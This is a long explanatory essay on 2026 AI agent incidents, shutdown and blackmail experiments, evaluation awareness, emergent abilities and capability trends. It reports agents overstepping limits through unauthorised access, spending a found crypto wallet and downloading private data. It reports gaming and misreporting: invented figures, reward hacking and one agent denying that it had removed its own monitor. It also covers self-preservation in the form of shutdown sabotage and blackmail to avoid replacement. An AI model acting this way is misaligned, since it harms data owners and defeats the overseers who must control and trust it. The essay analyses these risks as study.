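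OpenAI has since published more cases, several of which began with ordinary requests. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that was looking for earnings figures for a Californian county. It used an access key without permission, failed to find the figures, then invented some and presented them as coming from the source. Other agents tried to get past protections on American government websites while looking for public information. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's, names the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. The government data they reached was public, but agents also moved ChatGPT users' images to outside sites in at least 53 cases.

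In October OpenAI reported four more incidents, all from June. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, one agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In its chain of thought, the agent questioned whether it had permission, then justified using the money by supposing that the owner had abandoned it or that someone else would steal it anyway. Another agent, assigned to search for public information, downloaded 147,451 rows of an organisation's private data and did not tell its evaluators. OpenAI discovered three of the four incidents only in August or September.

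The delay suggests that there may be more cases than have been published. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has now notified more than a hundred organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI is also searching about 50 petabytes of records, which it expects to take months. Some of the notified organisations may conclude that nothing improper happened to them.

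In two cases from early October, AI agents disabled their own monitoring. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages on the office chat service as permission. Three days later OpenAI found that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed its own monitor while moving a program, to match the example it was copying. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI suggested "benign" over-persistence as one explanation in its report, but acknowledged that it did not yet have a satisfying one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

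These agents were running less than two weeks after OpenAI announced a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Either the pause had exceptions or OpenAI had begun to lift it, and its current status is unclear.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

In an experiment, unlike an unplanned incident, researchers can repeat the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail to see whether it matters. The two best-known experiments date from 2025 and used models that are now well behind the best.

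In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether models would allow someone to switch them off. Each model worked through a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, it was warned that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model could see and edit the program that carried out the shutdown. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged the program, in the worst case 97% of the time, even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to interfere. Others rarely or never did. Small changes in wording greatly affected how often models resisted, and telling a model that it would never run again made resistance more likely.

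Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model is told both to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, and it may reasonably be unsure which matters more. When the researchers stated that permitting the shutdown took priority, resistance disappeared in the models they tested. A wish to survive is therefore unlikely to explain the resistance in those models. The result is less reassuring about control, because a person who needs to stop a system in a hurry may not have written perfectly clear instructions beforehand.

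Anthropic's study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. In the main scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, the blackmail essentially stopped. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

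One objection is that the story leads the model to blackmail. The affair is one of very few facts in the inbox, the deadline is hours away and the scenario rules out milder ways to protest. A language model trained on millions of stories may continue this one as a thriller would. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had placed the important facts unnaturally close together, and they knew of no such case in real use at the time. The high percentages therefore apply to a contrived scenario and do not indicate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. They do show that training against harmful behaviour had not prevented it in this situation.

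Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language, in which researchers who were fond of their animals read too much into striking anecdotes. They asked for proper control conditions and more care with words such as "wants" and "pretends". The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this criticism, since nobody scripted the agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the warning about anecdotes still applies to them.

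After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first in the research set-up and then with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. In the customer version, the behaviour fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the attack. These results are preliminary, and they come from the company whose products they favour. If they hold up, a model's tendency to overstep depends heavily on its instructions and the software around it. But even a low rate may be too high, because in the July attack a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and hundreds of others then had them.

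### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Laboratory results are useful only if models behave similarly outside the laboratory. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. They scored each model on how reliably it rated a test as more likely to be a test than a real case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

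An AI model can behave differently when it concludes that it is being tested. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so some other difference between the trials might explain part of the gap.

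Apollo Research and OpenAI produced stronger evidence in a joint study the same year, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models also mentioned more often in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

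The Hugging Face agents recognised that they were in a test, but this did not restrain them, because they were trying to pass it. Recognising a test seems to improve a model's behaviour when the model takes the test to be about its conduct, but may worsen it when the test is about its score.

### Conflicting goals or too much zeal

These incidents are commonly interpreted in two ways. Some people think the agents tried too hard to complete badly designed tasks in environments that should have been better sealed. Others see the incidents as early signs that training is producing systems with goals that conflict with ours.

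A lot of evidence supports the first reading. Most of the activity came from impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. The agents also showed little of the drive to survive that the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Many volunteered for experiments that might end their run, because the result would help the others.

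But over-eagerness does not explain everything. Of the 100 agents that Wijk and colleagues analysed, 66 expressed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. These are useful for many purposes, and the same theory predicts that a capable system will gather them. In one of the June cases, an agent that knew it was not allowed on the internet kept improving its method of access after it had found another route to the answer, and even after the task was over. Over-eagerness can't account for that work, because the task no longer needed it, and it does not easily account for the false denial in October.

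OpenAI's review of its own training helps explain where such habits come from. In one exercise, a model had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the full reward. Another model took administrator rights that nobody had given it so that it could change the date on a post, and training rewarded that too. Such cheating and probing became more frequent as training went on. This is reward misspecification, as with the tomato agent, but in systems that can break into a company. Yoshua Bengio likewise argued in a September essay that when a grading program fails to detect cheating, it rewards it, which makes the model more likely to use the same method again.

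The two readings are therefore closer than they sound. An agent that crosses limits it has recognised to get a passing score is over-eager, and it is also misaligned in the plain sense that it pursues something its developers did not intend. The evidence doesn't show an agent with an aim of its own that lasts from one task to the next and stays hidden from people until the right moment, and the takeover arguments depend on something like that. The agents did pass notes to their successors and organise work across hundreds of runs, but every project the investigators traced was aimed at the scores on that week's test.

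On present evidence, the over-eager reading describes the models' motives better, but the other reading is right that the problem lies in the models as well as in the containment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. If the cause is training that rewards success by any route, better-sealed test environments will prevent some incidents, but the models will still tend to pursue success by any route.

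### The outages of November 2026

After a year like this, people naturally suspected AI when large computer systems failed. On 12 November 2026 an outage disrupted Microsoft's email. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for four and a half hours, the longest halt since September 2001. Systems then failed at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and at Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November.

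Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News on 16 November that an unnamed contact in the technology industry had blamed recent outages on "SI". Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) explains that SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the term President Trump wants officials to use for AI in general. The contact thought that AI tools that write and repair code work too fast for the older systems around them. Mullin also said that the outages were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack.

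Most of the causes that emerged were ordinary. An old router appears to have grounded the flights, JPMorgan had a software fault, and Apple blamed an internal update. Al-Aqidi (2026) notes in *America's Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* that officials told a congressional hearing on 18 November they had found no evidence that the outages were connected. These were early accounts, partly from organisations with a reason to play down their problems, and some experts wanted a fuller investigation. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

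The chief executive of a technology firm told the same newspaper that coincidence on this scale was "statistically improbable". Whether it was improbable depends on how many outages there usually are. Rob Karas, an official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, had his team compare the week with the previous 52, and it found outages were up only "a little bit". His remarks, in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), suggest that the week was unusual mainly because the failures hit well-known organisations and stranded travellers.

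AI did play a part in at least one of the outages, though no agent had to leave its limits. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the NSA failure to repairs for a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Someone had found the flaw with the help of AI a month earlier. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds such flaws so quickly that organisations have to hurriedly repair many systems at once. This is a real drawback of more capable AI, but the people who installed the repairs could also slow down or reverse them.

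In the Hugging Face case, investigators could match the credentials stored by OpenAI's agents with the ones Hugging Face had replaced, and could read the agents' messages to one another. Nobody has produced such evidence for the November outages.

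## Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

An AI system that resists control can do serious harm only if it is capable enough, so developers test their models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They have time to prepare if an ability improves steadily from one model to the next, but they may have none if it is missing from one model and strong in the next. Three questions about such a jump are easy to confuse: whether the change was abrupt, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether people noticed it in time.

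### The claim that abilities emerge

The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected dozens of tasks on which small language models failed and large ones succeeded. The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Size here means either the number of parameters, most of which are the weights described earlier, or the amount of computation used in training.

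One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition alone. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers usually plot size on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line through the first two points would reach about 32% for the largest model.

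Experts also misjudged what larger models would be able to do. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was at fault. Google later built PaLM without the major changes they had suggested, and the version with 540 billion parameters did better than guessing.

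Abilities do not appear at a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance while two models more than twice as large did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A small model may therefore have an ability that larger models lacked a year earlier.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and the model gets a mark only if all ten are correct. The chance of full success is then the accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

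| Accuracy on each step | Average mistakes in ten steps | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that makes steadily fewer mistakes seems to improve suddenly when researchers count only perfect answers, because that score stays near zero and then rises steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 50% of the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a 200-question test.

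Schaeffer and colleagues express this as a formula for a model with N parameters and an answer that is L tokens long:

Accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

The part in square brackets is the chance of getting one token right. The constant c is positive and α is negative, so this chance rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Raising it to the power L makes the curve steeper, especially for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula wrongly treats errors on different tokens as independent, but its curves resemble the published jumps.

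Researchers tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, success on the longer answers appeared suddenly in the largest model. When they re-marked the same answers by how many tokens they would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original right-or-wrong marking.

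Schaeffer and colleagues also examined earlier claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. This is weaker evidence if the same two rules also scored most of the tests. A better check used LaMDA's published outputs. The jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marks with scores based on the model's probabilities.

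Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the errors shrank steadily as the networks got larger. When they counted only the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks improved smoothly at recognising single handwritten characters but abruptly when they had to get several right together.

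Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, saying that some earlier claims appear to be mirages but that language models could still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had also considered the scoring problem a year earlier. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the size at which scores would start to rise.

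### Thresholds in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that in some cases even a continuous measure did not show gradual improvement, which implies that scoring rules do not explain every jump. They compared models by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

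Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematics problems in both languages, models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 11%, on a geometric average.

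For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This continuous measure also began to improve only after the threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so a model can improve its score without giving the right answer a higher probability. With four options, a model that gives 25% to the right answer and 75% to one wrong answer scores 1.125, where lower is better. If it spreads the 75% evenly over the three wrong answers, it scores 0.75.

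This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, although the rise after it was gradual. Models of different sizes got similar scores when their losses were equal, so a developer who knows the loss at which an ability starts to appear in one model can estimate when the next model will reach it, at least with the same training data. The developer can't do this for an ability that no model has yet shown, because the threshold is unknown.

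### Grokking and hidden progress

A network can also improve suddenly long after it seems to have finished learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In one case, they trained a network on half of all the possible division problems with 97 numbers. Within 1,000 training steps it answered nearly all of these correctly, but it had only memorised them. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. The researchers called this delayed success "grokking".

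Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside a similar network that learned addition with 113 numbers. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles, using a standard identity from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far around the circle each unit goes. Once the researchers knew the method, they could remove everything else from the network and measure how well the method worked alone. They could also remove the method and measure how much the network depended on it. Both measures changed steadily before the scores on unseen problems jumped.

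Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. In the last phase, weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers. Scores on unseen problems jumped only in this last phase, after the network had learned the general method.

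Hidden progress would be a good early warning if developers could measure it during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how AI models work, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the mechanism in the fully trained model, then apply them to copies saved earlier in training. This means they need to know what the network will learn before they can track its progress. That was possible for a tiny network doing one kind of sum, but it is much harder for a model with many abilities that nobody has listed.

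Grokking also depends heavily on training conditions. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the training data was barely sufficient. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. The review attributes this control to the size of the weights at the start of training. So grokking shows that improvement can come after a long delay, but not that this is common in commercial models.

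### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most studies of how a model's size affects its abilities train one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

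At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. But the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success, so a researcher who trained one model of each size would probably have seen a jump. The split remained under a continuous measure based on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the scoring rule alone could not have caused it.

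Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of working language models. They replaced part of each model with random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above that level. However, the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is much simpler than knowing the answers.

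Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied five sizes of the public Pythia model family, each trained from ten different random seeds. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by copying from an earlier part of it. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, at different points in training.

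The ability appeared when the models learned which earlier tokens to use. Components called attention heads control this by giving some tokens more influence than others. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model that had just learned a task into the copy saved immediately before, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. The saved copies were usually 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. The largest model also had only 410 million parameters. But the experiment identifies a physical change in the network that produces the ability, and a scoring rule could not cause such a change.

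*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) provides less direct evidence of sudden internal change. It reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, but these do not measure success at a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Overall, the evidence suggests that scoring rules create many apparent jumps, but some remain after researchers change the rule.

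Variation between training runs may matter more for safety testing than the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly, because one model's failure to learn a dangerous skill is weak evidence that another model of the same size will also fail.

### What the word "emergence" adds

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, object to calling these jumps emergence. In physics, the word describes a system that people can understand through a new and simpler set of quantities, and this need not happen suddenly. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and mass, without following every molecule.

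A sudden improvement does not show that a system is emergent in this sense, either. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may work only once its last piece is added, but nobody would call that emergence. They want evidence that a network has formed a simpler internal representation and uses it. One candidate is a model that was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board. Later work suggested that this picture might instead be a large collection of rules of thumb.

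They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they understand as solving many problems with a few adaptable ideas. A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but isn't intelligent in this sense. The distinction helps correct the idea that an AI might "wake up" as it grows, because a jump in a test score is no evidence that a mind has appeared. But a system that doesn't meet their standard for intelligence could still break into a computer network, so the distinction offers little reassurance about control.

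### When the task itself is all-or-nothing

The concern about unpredictable new abilities remains because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing, although Stanford HAI's article on the work of Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the work could perhaps put this concern to rest. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal a file doesn't get the file. If an AI agent's accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, its chance of stealing the file rises from 11% to 60%. Giving partial marks makes this change easier to predict, but the harm depends on the chance of full success.

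The chance of success can also jump without any change to the model. Suppose new software lets the agent check each step and repeat it once if it fails. A step that works 80% of the time then fails only if both attempts fail, so its success rate rises to 96%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. This works only if the agent can recognise a failure and the first mistake does no lasting damage.

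Running many copies has a similar effect. At 50% accuracy per step, a single agent has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten steps, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of 700 independent agents will succeed. Real agents are not independent, and copies of one model may all fail at the same point. But they can also share a success, as happened with the Hugging Face credentials.

The same arithmetic can help defenders. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, ten extra steps, such as further security checks, would reduce its chance of success from 35% to 12%. But at 99% per step, the chance would fall only from 90% to 82%. A defence that works well against one model may therefore do little against a slightly more reliable one.

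Developers could predict some of these changes by testing each step separately, before any model can complete the whole task. But they would need to know the steps, and an agent may complete the task in a different way, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Undesirable behaviour can also appear after a small change in the model. Nanda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Pan and others in which enlarging a model by as little as 30% made it start exploiting flaws in its reward.

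Whether people notice a new ability in time depends on when and how they test for it. A test that gives a model one attempt and no tools can miss what many agents could do with better software. Frequent tests with realistic tools and many attempts would miss less. The faster models improve, the more frequent the tests need to be (see "How fast AI has improved, and whether AI research by AI could speed it up").

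## How fast AI has improved, and whether AI research by AI could speed it up

In the study of technology, a discontinuity is a single advance worth years of progress at the earlier rate. To measure one, we subtract the score that the trend predicted for a new model's release date from the model's actual score, then divide by the trend's yearly rise. If scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a model scores 30 points above the trend, it represents two years of progress at once. Progress can also be fast, or speed up, without any discontinuity. The difference matters for control because people can project a steep trend forward and prepare, but they can't foresee a discontinuity that way.

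### A broad index

A single test is a poor measure of several years of AI progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the website Globaia, Epoch uses results from models that took several tests to estimate how hard each test is, then gives every model a single score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new results.

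Progress on this index nearly doubled in pace during 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the best score has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

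Individual records have stayed close to that line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 three months later. The trend predicted a rise of a little under 4 points over those months, so o1 was about two months ahead of it, far short of a discontinuity of years. The next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, was only 2 points higher, which brought the best score back almost exactly to the line. The index could still hide a leap in one dangerous ability, because it combines that ability with many others.

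### Single tests that leapt

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

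The foundation published a second score for Astra on the same day, 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries its moves back. The lower score came from a standard harness used for every company's model, and the higher one from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage what information its model has available during a long game. Only the lower score can be fairly compared with the March results. But the higher one may be a better guide to what the model can do in practice, since anyone who uses a model for a serious purpose, including an attacker, will look for software that gets the best performance from it.

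Correcting a benchmark's questions can change a score as much as a new harness can. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, when the set had 50 problems, and Astra later scored 97.6%. Between those two results, Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers and cut Tier 4 to 43 corrected problems. If a tenth of the answers in an answer key are wrong, even a perfect mathematician can score only about 90%. Part of the rise could therefore come from the corrections, but they could not plausibly explain all of it, since the score rose by more than 90 points.

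We can't convert either leap into years of progress, because neither test had existed long enough to show a trend. Designers also aim new tests just beyond what current models can do, so even steady improvement would produce a steep rise in scores soon after release. All-or-nothing marking makes the rise steeper still (see "Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly").

Hacking is a clearer case of results above an established trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. AISI also uses a simulated network attack that takes 32 steps. If a task of that length required every step to succeed, and the steps were independent, raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% would raise the chance of completing it from 19% to 72%.

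### METR's time horizon

A score of 62.7% on a set of games tells a layperson little about what an AI system could do at work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a more intuitive unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. They worked at METR, which has people do a set of mostly software tasks against the clock, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve to the results:

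P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time and 48-hour tasks 20% of the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be trusted to work unsupervised for 12 hours.

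Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on its original tasks, and every 89 days since 2024 on a revised set. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 170 hours requires nearly four doublings, which would take more than two years at the slower rate and less than one at the faster.

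The latest values are much less certain than the chart makes them look. METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if its tasks include some that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's 95% range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It later said that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with that set of tasks.

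Two outside checks suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In one, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One possible bias remains untested. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would have finished sooner. Those tasks would then have looked shorter than they were, and METR would have underestimated the growth.

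The statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks which take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models took 21 months to get from 4 minutes to 40, mostly within the easier range, and then only 14 months to get from 40 minutes to 12 hours. If the 12-hour figure is roughly right, recent progress has sped up by more than the raw figures suggest.

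### Tests and real work

METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, both of which much real work lacks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

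In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the length of task that AI could handle in October at an 80% success rate. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Forecasters who extend METR's trend using capability scores get task lengths 33 and 41 times as great. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

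This is the best evidence against taking the benchmark trends at face value, though the comparison is not quite fair. METR timed skilled people who were new to the task, and an expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this but notes that it would not fully explain a 33-fold gap. The slow growth may also be misleading, because staff choose which tasks to give an AI system. If they give it harder ones as it improves, its success rate will rise slowly even while its ability rises fast.

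### Whether experts saw it coming

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI will do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People close to the field have been surprised too. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in a November blog post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic.

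Forecasts of what AI would do in practice have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, described AI systems that take over AI research and then improve very rapidly. Mowshowitz thinks actual progress is several months ahead of that timeline, because research at Anthropic has sped up sooner than the scenario predicted. Naam finds that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, since Mowshowitz is judging the pace of research and Naam is judging the tasks an AI system can finish unaided. They disagree about how much AI's ability to finish such tasks limits the pace of research.

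### The feedback loop

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes how this could keep speeding up AI development. If a company hands much of its coding and experiments to AI, it could finish the next model sooner. That model could then do more of the work, so the one after it would arrive sooner too. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI).

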